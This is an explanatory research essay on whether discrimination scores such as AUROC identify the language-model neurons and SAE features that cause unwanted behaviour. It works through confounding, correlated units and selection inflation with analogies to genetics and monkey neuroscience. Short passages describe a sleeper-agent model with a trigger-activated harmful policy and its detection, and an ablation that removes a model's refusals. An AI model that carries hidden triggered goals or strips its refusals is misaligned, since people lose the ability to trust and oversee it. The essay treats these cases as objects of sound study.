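# Whether single-unit discrimination scores identify the units that cause unwanted model behaviour

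## What does a discrimination score measure, and what would show that a unit causes a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Some of what these models write is unwanted, such as insults, invented facts or instructions for a crime. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside the network that produce its output. Many researchers in the field hope to find a small part of the network that produces an unwanted behaviour, so that engineers can weaken that part without changing the rest.

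To find the units that cause a behaviour, researchers often collect texts that show it and texts that do not, run them through the model, and record how strongly each unit responds. They then rank the units by a discrimination score, which measures how well each unit's response alone separates the two groups of texts. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) scored neurons this way in *Whispering Experts*, using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia. They wrote that the neurons responsible for toxicity "can be determined by their power to discriminate ...". *SGM* (2025) applies the same scoring to models that take in images as well as text.

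Recognising toxic text is a different task from producing it, and the quoted claim relies on an inference from the first to the second. That inference may be sound, but judging it requires some detail about what a neuron is.

### Neurons and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (also called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP), which works on each token separately. Both blocks compute a vector and add it to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer ℓ as a plain sum:

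h_ℓ = h₀ + Σ (Attnₖ + MLPₖ), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h₀ is the vector that stands for the token at the start. The feed-forward term breaks up further. Mor Geva and colleagues set out the usual reading in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). Leaving out constant terms, the block's output is

MLP(h) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Each i is one neuron, with an input vector kᵢ (the "key") and an output vector vᵢ (the "value"), both fixed once training ends. The dot product kᵢ · h measures how well the current state h matches the key, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation. The block multiplies vᵢ by aᵢ and adds the product to the stream. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes the key as determining when the neuron is active and the value as specifying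 what it writes back. Many newer models compute the activation as a product of two such matches, but the output is still a number times a fixed vector.

Neurons have a drawback as objects of study. Many of them respond to several concepts that seem to have nothing to do with one another, which makes any single label for them doubtful. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around this. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first:

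z = σ(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z + b_out

Training pushes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and there are far more features than there are numbers in h. When a feature is active, it contributes its activation times its own column of W_out, so it has the same form as a neuron. But a neuron is a working part of the model, while a feature belongs to an approximation fitted afterwards. Features are not always easier to interpret than neurons, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small difference between them. From here on, "unit" means either a neuron or a feature.

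A unit's activation depends on its input side. The unit's effect on the model's behaviour depends on that activation, the unit's output vector, and how later layers process that vector.

### How the scores work

A text has many tokens, so a unit has many activations on it. Suau and colleagues keep the largest one, taken before the nonlinear function, which leaves one number per text. Suppose that a neuron gives these maxima on six invented comments:

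- toxic: 2.9, 1.7, 0.8
- harmless: 1.1, 0.3, 0.1

The simplest score is the difference in class means, here 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. Its weakness is that it depends on the neuron's scale: multiply every activation by ten and the score grows tenfold, though the neuron separates the comments no better than before. The statistic d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory, removes the scale by dividing by the spread within each group:

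d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two means and σ is now the standard deviation that the groups share. Pooling the two groups' variances gives σ ≈ 0.83 for the six comments, and d′ ≈ 1.56.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the activations, not the distances between them. The curve plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text activates the unit more than a randomly chosen harmless one. With three comments of each kind, there are nine pairs to compare. The toxic comments at 2.9 and 1.7 are each higher than all three harmless ones, while the one at 0.8 is higher than those at 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than the one at 1.1. The toxic comment is therefore higher in eight of the nine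 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A unit that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that ranks every toxic text above every harmless text scores 1.

Average precision is also calculated from the ranking. At each toxic comment, counting down from the highest activation, we calculate the fraction of comments so far that are toxic, then average these fractions. Here they are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average 0.92. This score depends on the mix of examples. If the set contained ten copies of each harmless comment, the last fraction would fall to 3/13 and average precision to 0.74, while AUROC would stay at 0.89. Suau and colleagues ranked neurons by average precision in earlier work and switched to AUROC partly because its chance level is 0.5 whatever the balance of classes.

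If activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC and d′ carry the same information. Take one activation from each group and subtract. The difference has mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance 2σ², and AUROC is the probability that it comes out above zero, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a d′ of 2 to 0.92 and a d′ of 3 to 0.98. The six comments, with d′ ≈ 1.56, ought to give 0.86, and the count of pairs gave 0.89. The formula also shows AUROC running out of room at the top: a unit with d′ = 4 and one with d′ = 6 both score above 0.99, and sampling noise could easily swap them.

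AUROC depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, so a neuron whose activation rises from 0.01 on harmless text to 0.02 on toxic text can score a perfect 1 while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. The calculation also doesn't use the output vector vᵢ. Replacing vᵢ with zeros would disconnect the neuron from the rest of the model without changing its score on the same texts. The same is true for the difference in means, d′ and average precision.

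A discrimination score is marginal, meaning that it measures one unit without the others. Its joint counterpart is the probe, a simple classifier trained on many activations at once, whose limits are well known. Barez and colleagues list several reasons why an accurate probe need not have found anything the model uses. For example, the probe may have learned something that only accompanies the property of interest, or later layers may never use the information. They also describe a 2024 study in which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues examined a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt sets off. MacDiarmid's team built a detector from yes-and-no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It identified triggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99. The team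 attributed this to the activations with and without the trigger lying so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Such a detector is very good for flagging triggered prompts, but when many directions score near 1, a high score does little to single out any of them.

### What the labels describe

Every discrimination score needs labels, and the label "toxic" can describe either the text the model reads or the text it writes. A label can also record how the model responds, such as whether it refuses a request. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

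In their toxicity work, Suau and colleagues took their labels from comments that people had written and the model only read, but tested their intervention on continuations that the model wrote. Toxicity in what the model reads and toxicity in what it writes are certainly related, since GPT2-XL without the intervention had a toxicity score of 0.75 when continuing toxic prompts and 0.28 when continuing harmless ones. But 0.28 is still well above zero, and a neuron that responds to insults in a prompt has no obvious role in producing an insult when the prompt contains none.

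Labelling the model's own output instead brings the score closer to the target but doesn't solve the problem. Once the model has written an insult, the insult becomes part of its input at the next step, and any neuron that responds to insults will activate. A researcher who takes the maximum activation over the whole continuation cannot tell such a neuron from one that helped produce the insult. Measuring activations only before the first toxic token would be fairer.

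*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows that a model can stop refusing requests while keeping the moral information that refusal might have depended on. The study's "refusal direction" is the average activations on requests the model refuses minus the average on those it accepts, measured in OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. A direction is a pattern across many units, so this is not a single-unit result. Deleting the direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero. A probe could still read the moral content of a text from the activations with perfect accuracy, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The deletion test covers only one model, and its starting refusal rate of 25% is low.

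The same split appears in single features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, examined 6,800 SAE features, 100 from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its output vector most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on that list. For the output score, they sharply increased the feature's activation on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how far the listed tokens rose in the model's prediction.

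Most features scored high on one measure and near zero on the other. High input scores clustered in the first half of the network and high output scores in the last third, with few high scores of either kind in between. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is about five in a million. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had a low input score and a high output score, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

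So a unit can detect a pattern without helping to produce it. It is less clear from this study how often that holds for behaviours like toxicity. The input score measures how well two lists of words match and is not an AUROC, so the "hair" feature could still separate some set of texts very well despite its input score of zero. The output score detects only a push towards particular tokens, so it may miss a feature that changes the output through several later layers. Choosing features by output score did improve steering. On AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model rates steered text, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of the larger model and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

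### What it takes to call a unit a cause

To find out what a unit does, researchers change it and watch. Let M be some measure of the behaviour, such as the probability that the model's continuation is toxic. The causal effect of unit i on an input x is

sᵢ(x) = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with aᵢ set to another value)

and averaging over many inputs gives the unit's effect on the behaviour, sᵢ. The rest of the model computes as usual, so the change works its way through all the later layers. If the new value is zero, or the unit's own average, the procedure is ablation. If it is the value that the unit takes on some other input, or in another model, the procedure is activation patching: one might run a hostile prompt and give the unit the activation it had on a polite one. The choice of replacement affects the answer, and both methods can mislead, for instance when other units make up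 for the loss.

"Causes" covers several claims of different strength. A unit contributes to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour at all. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears without it. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the fraction of the behaviour that ablation removes. If a model writes 40 toxic continuations per hundred prompts, and 36 after an ablation, the unit's necessity is 0.1. A unit is sufficient if it can bring about the behaviour by itself. Researchers can test this by patching its activation into a run where the behaviour would not otherwise occur.

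A unit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. If either of two units can trigger a refusal alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, and ablating them one at a time will suggest that neither matters. If refusal needs both at once, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. For one neuron among hundreds of thousands, the only realistic claim is usually that it contributes to the behaviour, and then the size of the contribution matters. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing any ablation with the ablation of an equal number of randomly chosen components, since damaging a network anywhere tends to change something.

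A unit's effect on a behaviour can also be positive or negative, and a high discrimination score does not show which. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied models that read proteins as strings of amino acids and fill in a missing one, often by copying it from a repeated segment. They computed an AUROC for each neuron on each of a list of concepts, including "this position lies inside a repeat", and separately estimated how much the neuron contributed to the right answer. The neurons that best matched the repeat concept often worked against the correct completion. The study had already narrowed its neurons to those that mattered for the task, and its effects are gradient-based estimates averaged over groups, so it cannot show whether good detectors matter more than other neurons in general.

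### The comparison with genetics

Geneticists have long run a similar search, called a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They read hundreds of thousands or millions of genetic variants from people with and without a disease, and test separately whether each variant is more common among the patients. With so many tests, some variants will look associated by luck, so the customary threshold is a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, roughly the usual 0.05 divided by a million independent tests. Researchers who study networks also test each candidate alone, and the numbers are similar. The larger protein model in Pomerants and colleagues' study has about 200,000 neurons, and the SAEs that Arad and colleagues used for the smaller Gemma model hold more than 400,000 features. In both fields, researchers look hardest at the top of the list. Geneticists learned early that a variant at the top often doesn't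 contribute to the disease itself but lies near one that does, because people inherit nearby stretches of DNA together.

This argument relies on an analogy with genetics, which is weak in some places. The largest difference is that people who study networks can run an experiment that geneticists cannot. Anyone with access to a model's weights can set an activation to any value, rerun the same prompt, and compare the results. Many of the statistical methods in genetics exist because geneticists cannot change one letter in the DNA of ten thousand patients to see who falls ill.

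Other differences make causes harder to identify in networks than in genetics. Inherited variants do not cause one another, but an active unit in layer 5 changes the activations of units in layer 6 and beyond, so a late unit may score well only because the real cause affects it. Inherited DNA is also in place before the disease and is not changed by it, whereas a model's activations respond to the text it has just produced, so a unit's association with toxic output can be a consequence of that output. The analogy is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, each of which needs to be tested in experiments on models.

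### The question in exact form

For a given behaviour, each unit in a model has a discrimination score Aᵢ and a causal effect sᵢ, which is positive when ablating the unit reduces the behaviour. The question is whether a unit's rank by Aᵢ predicts its rank by sᵢ. Barez and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, intervention-effect agreement, which is the correlation between the importance that a method assigns and the effect that an intervention produces. They compute it across inputs for a given component, but judging a ranking of units requires computing it across units.

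Some evaluations already score detection and steering separately. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for SAE features, has one score for how prominently a feature activates on its concept, another for how selectively it does so, and a third for how well it steers the model's output. It then averages the three, so a feature that detects its concept very well but steers badly can still get a respectable overall score.

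An engineer will change only the highest-scoring units, so a practical test is whether, say, the top 100 have a larger effect on the behaviour than 100 others from the same layers with similar levels of activity. A correlation over all units is less useful because most units have almost no effect on any given behaviour. A ranking can also miss the units that contribute most to the behaviour if their scores are middling. Ablating only the top scorers will not reveal this failure, because the missed units are never tested.

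## How can a unit that causes nothing get a high score?

A unit that contributes nothing to a behaviour can still score well if its activation rises and falls with those of units that do contribute. A short calculation, which geneticists and neuroscientists also use, gives the score it will get.

### Scores when the behaviour is a weighted sum

Let y measure the behaviour on one text, such as how toxic the model's continuation is. Suppose that y is a weighted sum of the activations of n units:

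y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + e

Here xᵢ is the activation of unit i, shifted and scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The weight bᵢ is how much unit i adds to y for each standard deviation of activation. The term e is everything else that affects y, and we assume for now that it is uncorrelated with the units. Language models are not linear, but a score that fails in this simple model is not guaranteed to work in a more complicated one.

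The marginal association of unit i is its covariance with y. The covariance with a sum is the sum of the covariances, and the covariance of two standardised units is their correlation, Rᵢⱼ. Therefore

cov(xᵢ, y) = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ bⱼ = (R b)ᵢ

where R is the matrix of correlations between units. A unit's correlation with itself is 1, so its association is its own weight plus a share of every other unit's weight, in proportion to the correlation between the two.

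Ablation gives a different number. Replacing unit i with its average removes the term bᵢxᵢ and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. On a text where the unit is one standard deviation above its average, y falls by exactly bᵢ, whatever the correlations are.

AUROC puts the units in the same order as the association does, at least when the activations and y jointly follow a bell curve. If a text counts as positive whenever y is above its median, then

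AUROC = ½ + (2/π) arcsin(r/√2)

where r is the association divided by the standard deviation of y, a divisor that is the same for every unit.

Now take three units. A and B each have a weight of 0.5 and correlate 0.2 with each other. C has a weight of zero and correlates 0.7 with both. The association of A is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, and B's is the same. The association of C is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7. With the standard deviation of y set to 1, the results are:

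| Unit | Weight | Association | AUROC | Fall in y on ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0 |

C ranks first even though it causes nothing. It would have these correlations if it were roughly 0.58 times the sum of A and B, plus some noise. C would then score highest because it is a slightly noisy copy of the total, while A and B each account for only part of the behaviour. In a language model, a unit in a late layer might combine several signs of hostility to predict whether a moderator's reply comes next, but have no influence on whether the model writes an insult. If that unit ranked first, ablating it alone would not change toxicity.

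A unit that does cause the behaviour can also score no better than chance. If A has a weight of 1, B has a weight of 0.5, and the correlation between them is −0.5, then A's association is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and B's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. B's AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet ablating B lowers y by 0.5. B pushes y up, but A tends to be low when B is high, and the two effects cancel. If B's weight were 0.3, its association would be −0.2, and B would appear to suppress the behaviour. Negative correlations like this could arise if one unit responded to slurs and another to veiled insults, and few texts contained both.

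When the relationship isn't linear, two units that both cause a behaviour can each score at chance. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, give the example of two neurons that are each either on or off, and a signal that is present when exactly one of them is on. Together the neurons determine the signal, but each is on half the time whether or not the signal is present. No weighted sum of the two captures this relationship, so a joint score based on one would miss it too.

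### Linkage disequilibrium

In a genome-wide association study, xᵢ is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries, and y is a trait such as body weight. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, start from the same weighted sum. Their subject is fine-mapping, the statistical search for the causal variants among many correlated ones. For each variant, a study reports a z-score, which is the estimated effect of that variant alone divided by its standard error. Several fine-mapping methods assume that the whole list of z-scores, ẑ, follows

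ẑ ~ N(R z, R), where z = b√N/σ

N is the number of people and σ is the standard deviation of the error term. The z-scores therefore centre on R b multiplied by a constant. The second R in the formula gives the covariance of the sampling errors, which are correlated in the same way as the variants. If one variant gets a high score by chance, the variants correlated with it tend to get high scores too. *Beyond SNP heritability* derives the same relation one variant at a time, with each variant's estimate equal to a sum of the true effects of all the variants, each multiplied by a covariance.

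Genetic variants that lie close together are correlated because parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, which usually keeps those variants together for many generations. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium and usually report it as r², the square of the correlation.

The strongest genetic association with obesity lies in two stretches of a gene called FTO that do not code for protein. Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, describe 89 common variants there, spread over about 47,000 letters of DNA, with r² of at least 0.8 among Europeans, which is a correlation of about 0.9 or more. If just one of the 89 had an effect, the formula would give each variant correlated with it about nine-tenths of the same association, and sampling noise could easily make one of those variants show the strongest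 association.

Claussnitzer and colleagues used other kinds of evidence to look for the causal variant. They first compared the surrounding sequence with that of other species, reasoning that evolution preserves sequences that regulate genes. The top-ranked variant, rs1421085, correlates perfectly with rs1558902, the variant with the strongest reported association, so no sample, however large, could have separated the two by their association with obesity. Experiments in fat-cell precursors then showed that the risk version of rs1421085 prevents a repressor protein from binding to the DNA, which doubles the activity of two genes, IRX3 and IRX5, up to 1.2 million letters away. The cells then develop into a type that stores energy instead of burning it as heat. When the team changed that one letter to the harmless version in a patient's cells, heat production rose sevenfold.

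FTO was an obvious candidate because the variants lie inside it, and Claussnitzer and colleagues list earlier studies that implicated FTO and several other genes. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* describes FTO as a bystander. Later work in live mice supports the view that the variants act through the distant genes. *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry* reports that deleting the regulatory stretch around the variant altered the activity of Irx3 and Irx5 and reduced weight gain on a high-fat diet. Because the deletion removed the whole stretch, it is weaker evidence about the single DNA letter than the edit in human cells.

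The case involves two problems. Association could not show which of the 89 variants mattered, and the variants' position suggested the wrong gene. The first problem applies directly to language models, where two units with nearly identical activations will have nearly identical scores, although ablation can tell them apart. The second applies more loosely. Researchers usually name a unit after the texts that activate it, and the name, like the variants' position inside FTO, may mislead them about how the unit affects the behaviour.

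### Choice correlations in the macaque brain

Neuroscientists use a score called choice probability, which is almost the same as the score in language-model research. They show an animal the same stimulus many times and check whether a neuron fires more when the animal makes one choice than when it makes the other. Choice probability is the probability that the neuron's response on a random trial with the first choice exceeds its response on a random trial with the second, so it is an AUROC. Choice correlation is the correlation between the neuron's response and the animal's underlying estimate of the stimulus.

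Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, write the choice correlation of neuron k as

Cₖ = (Σw)ₖ / √(σₖ² wᵀΣw)

where w holds the weights that the brain gives to the neurons, Σ is the covariance of their responses when the stimulus is fixed, and σₖ² is the variance of neuron k. For standardised neurons, Σ is R and w is b, so the numerator is R b again. The denominator is then the standard deviation of the estimate, which is the same for all neurons.

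Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014), in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*, simulated 1,000 neurons that responded to the direction in which an animal was moving. They used 500 of the neurons to make left-or-right decisions and gave the other 500 no weight. The ignored neurons still had choice probabilities different from chance as long as their noise was correlated with that of the neurons in use. The effect was larger when noise correlations depended more strongly on how similar the neurons' preferences were.

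Experiments on two areas of the macaque brain provide a test in living animals. In the task that Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues analysed, a monkey sat on a motion platform facing a screen. Either the platform moved or a pattern on the screen simulated movement, and the monkey reported with an eye movement whether it was heading left or right of straight ahead. The recordings covered 129 neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) and 88 in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). The median choice correlation was higher in VIP, whether the monkey felt or saw the movement (p < 0.001 for both). Neurons in the two areas discriminated directions about equally well, so the difference was not due to more accurate neurons in VIP.

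In other sessions, experimenters silenced one area with the drug muscimol and measured the smallest difference in direction that the monkey could reliably detect. Silencing VIP, the area more correlated with the animals' choices, had no significant effect. Silencing MSTd made performance substantially worse, as Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki reported in *Causal Links between Dorsal Medial Superior Temporal Area Neurons and Multisensory Heading*. The VIP recordings and inactivations came from different monkeys, which might have explained the mismatch between VIP's high correlation and the lack of effect. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues therefore repeated the inactivation in another monkey, at VIP sites where they had already found neurons with high choice correlations, and got a similar result.

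Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues show that their data are consistent with VIP being like unit C in the first example, but also with nearly the opposite explanation. They first calculated what the choice correlations would be if the brain weighted its neurons to be as accurate as possible. In that case, a neuron's choice correlation equals the animal's detection threshold divided by the neuron's own threshold, so it depends on how well the neuron discriminates and not directly on its weight. When the monkey felt the movement, choice correlations in MSTd were close to this prediction, at 1.11 times the predicted size (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.54). In VIP they were 2.37 times the predicted size (1.97 to 3.08).

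In one model that could explain the excess, VIP shares noise with MSTd but has little weight. The brain weights MSTd about 14 times as heavily, so silencing VIP changes little. In the other model, the two areas share almost no noise and VIP has slightly more weight than MSTd, although the best weighting would favour MSTd by nearly three to one. Silencing VIP then removes noise along with useful information, so accuracy stays about the same. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues think the first model is much more likely, because the second would mean that the brain extracts less than 1% of the information in a population of 1,000 neurons, against around 80% for the first. They propose testing this by silencing VIP gradually. If VIP has too much weight, the monkey's performance should improve before it gets worse.

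The second model is consistent with the claim that ablation gives b. The linear example measured y itself, whereas the muscimol experiments measured the accuracy of the monkey's judgements. Removing a unit can change individual judgements without changing their overall accuracy. Researchers who ablate units in a language model and check only an overall benchmark score could miss a unit's contribution in the same way.

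Other evidence mostly favours a small role for VIP. According to *Vestibular System and Self-Motion*, weak electrical stimulation of MSTd shifted monkeys' judgements of heading from visual motion, while stimulation of VIP did not. But *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* treats VIP's role as unresolved, since an earlier study found evidence that it was causal. The weighted sum also leaves out possible feedback. *Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* notes that a neuron may follow the choice because higher areas send the decision back to it. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues argue that such simple feedback would pull choice correlations towards the predicted values, whereas VIP's are about twice those values.

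These experiments silenced whole brain areas, so they do not test single neurons. They were stricter than the usual scoring of language-model units in one respect, because they held the stimulus fixed. This removes any correlation that exists only because the neuron and the choice both depend on the stimulus. A language model that reads the same prompt twice produces the same activations up to its first new word, so there is no natural variation to study at that stage. Researchers instead compare different texts, which differ in many ways besides the behaviour.

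### Confounding

So far e, the part of y that the units do not account for, has been uncorrelated with every unit. If that is not so, the association gains another term:

cov(xᵢ, y) = (R b)ᵢ + cov(xᵢ, e)

A confounder is something outside the set of measured units that affects both a unit's activation and the behaviour. The classic confounder in genetics is ancestry. In a hypothetical study that draws equal numbers of people from two populations, a harmless variant has a frequency of 60% in the first and 20% in the second. A disease affects 20% of the first population and 10% of the second because their diets differ. Two-thirds of the patients then come from the first population, and the variant has a frequency of 47% among patients and 39% among healthy people. Within each population, the variant is equally common in patients and healthy people. Geneticists call this population stratification,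 and they deal with it by comparing people of similar ancestry or by including estimates of ancestry in the regression. Ancestry can also make two variants correlated even if they are far apart or on different chromosomes.

In language-model research, the problem is most serious when the labels describe text that people wrote. No unit in the model helped to produce that text, so no unit had any causal effect on the label. A unit's score then comes entirely from things that affected both the writer's words and the unit's activation, such as topic. If people are ruder when they argue about politics, a unit that responds to politicians' names will separate rude comments from polite ones.

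Text length can have the same effect even on a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Suau and colleagues, in the toxicity study from the previous section, kept each neuron's largest activation over a text. Suppose a neuron's activations are pure noise, independent from one token to the next, and that toxic texts have 60 tokens and harmless ones 30. One text of each kind gives 90 activations in total, and the largest is equally likely to be any of them. It therefore comes from the toxic text with probability 60/90, which gives the neuron an AUROC of 0.67. If the toxic texts were the shorter ones, the AUROC would be 0.33. Activations on neighbouring tokens are not independent in practice, which would bring both figures closer to 0.5.

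A third cause is a difference in format between the harmful and harmless prompts. A researcher might take harmful requests from a collection of attempts to trick chatbots, many of which use role-play, and harmless requests from a list of plain questions. A unit that detects role-play would then get a high score for harm.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) measured how much an unwanted property, the "nuisance", affects a probe meant to detect another property, the "target". Accuracy cannot reveal this effect. For example, let the target T and the nuisance N each be 0 or 1, and compare a score equal to T with one equal to T + 0.5N. On the second score, every text with T = 1 gets at least 1 and every text with T = 0 gets at most 0.5. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, although the second also responds to the nuisance.

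Klein trained probes on the activations of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using data in which the nuisance matched the target in 90% of cases. Klein then edited the test texts so that only the nuisance changed, and measured how far the probe's score moved as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes. In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food. Among the Qwen probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap. In short biographies of surgeons and nurses, 65 of the 70 ordinary Qwen probes were equivalent in AUROC, and changing the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap. Across the main experiments, the rank correlation between a probe's AUROC and its sensitivity to the nuisance ranged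 from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing a probe with a higher AUROC did not reliably reduce that sensitivity.

The sensitivity depended mainly on the training data. In ordinary product reviews, writers refer to themselves about as often when they are pleased as when they are not. But the probes became sensitive to first-person wording when Klein chose training reviews in which it was correlated with negative opinions. Most of the directional effect disappeared when the two were independent in the training data.

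An appendix covers toxicity, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance feature. The most accurate probes trained on the correlated data ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein also tried replacing the name of the group, which moved the scores by 24% to 50% of the gap. Those figures are less reliable because the two language models that checked the edits rejected most of them, often for changing the comment's meaning.

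Klein studied probes that combine many activations, not single neurons, and examined only what a score responds to in the text. Still, the T + 0.5N example applies equally to a single neuron, and picking the best of several hundred thousand neurons is also a way of fitting a score to the data. Klein also found a partial remedy that researchers could try on single units. Selecting probes by their AUROC on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree reduced sensitivity to the nuisance wherever the usually selected probe had been sensitive to it, and lowered ordinary AUROC by no more than 0.012 on average. This method requires labels for the nuisance, so it helps only with confounders that someone has thought of.

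### When the marginal ranking is right

If the units are uncorrelated with one another and with e, R b equals b and the ranking is correct. Scores can also be informative under a looser condition. Gu and colleagues simulated neurons that shared noise within each of the two groups of 500, but not between the groups. The second group's choice probabilities then rose with the weight they gave that group, and were at chance when the weight was zero. Within a group, though, correlated neurons could still raise one another's scores.

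Many weak correlations can add up to a misleading score. Suppose that 100 uncorrelated units each have a weight of 0.05, and that another unit has a weight of zero and a correlation of 0.05 with each of them. Each cause then has an association of 0.05, while the unit that causes nothing has an association of 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25, five times as large. If the signs of its correlations were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, leaving an association typically around 0.025. So a behaviour with many small causes is especially likely to produce a misleading top scorer if some unit correlates with the causes as a group. Researchers could check for this by measuring R among their top units, and a later section reports such measurements for neurons that predict hallucination.

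A high-scoring correlate may also be a cause, because units in early layers affect units in later ones, which the weighted sum left out. Suppose that a unit in layer 6 has a weight of 0.5, and that a unit in layer 5 drives it, with a correlation of 0.7. The layer-5 unit has no direct weight, but its association with y is 0.35, and ablating it lowers y by the same 0.35 because the layer-6 unit falls too. The marginal score is correct in this case. Now suppose that the layer-6 unit drives a unit in layer 7 that has no effect on y, again with a correlation of 0.7. The layer-7 unit's association with y is also 0.35, but ablating it does not change y. The scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases, though knowing which layers the units are in helps to show which is possible.

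Strong correlations are harmless to the ranking if they are all equal. When every pair of units has the same positive correlation ρ,

(R b)ᵢ = (1 − ρ)bᵢ + ρ Σⱼ bⱼ

The second term is the same for every unit, so ranking units by association gives the same order as ranking them by weight. If the sum of the weights is positive, units with zero weight score above chance, but they still rank below units with a positive weight. The two rankings can differ when some units are more strongly correlated with the causes than others are.

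Even when the correlations are equal, the factor 1 − ρ brings the scores closer together. At ρ = 0.9, two units whose weights differ by 0.1 have associations that differ by only 0.01. If y has a standard deviation of 1 and the associations are small, a difference of 0.01 reaches twice its standard error at about 8,000 texts, and Suau and colleagues had 2,500.

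## How much does picking the best of many units inflate its score?

The scores in the last section were exact. In practice, a researcher estimates each score from a limited number of texts, so part of it is luck. For one unit chosen in advance, the luck is as likely to be bad as good. But a researcher who scores hundreds of thousands of units and keeps the best will mostly keep units whose luck was good.

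### The best score among units that predict nothing

If a unit's activation has nothing to do with the behaviour, the AUROC measured on n₁ texts with the behaviour and n₀ without it varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

With 100 texts of each kind this is 0.041, and such a unit would score above 0.6 less than 1% of the time.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, searched all 348,160 feed-forward neurons of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, for neurons that predict wrong answers. The largest of 348,160 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 4.65 standard deviations above the mean. So if every one of those neurons were pure noise, the best would still score about 0.5 + 4.65 × 0.041 = 0.69 on 100 texts per class. The same calculation gives these figures for other cases:

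| Texts per class | Standard error | Best of 1,000 noise units | Best of 348,160 noise units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The number of texts affects how much the best score is inflated more than the number of units does. With the 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments that Suau and colleagues used, the best of 348,160 neurons with purely random activations would score about 0.57.

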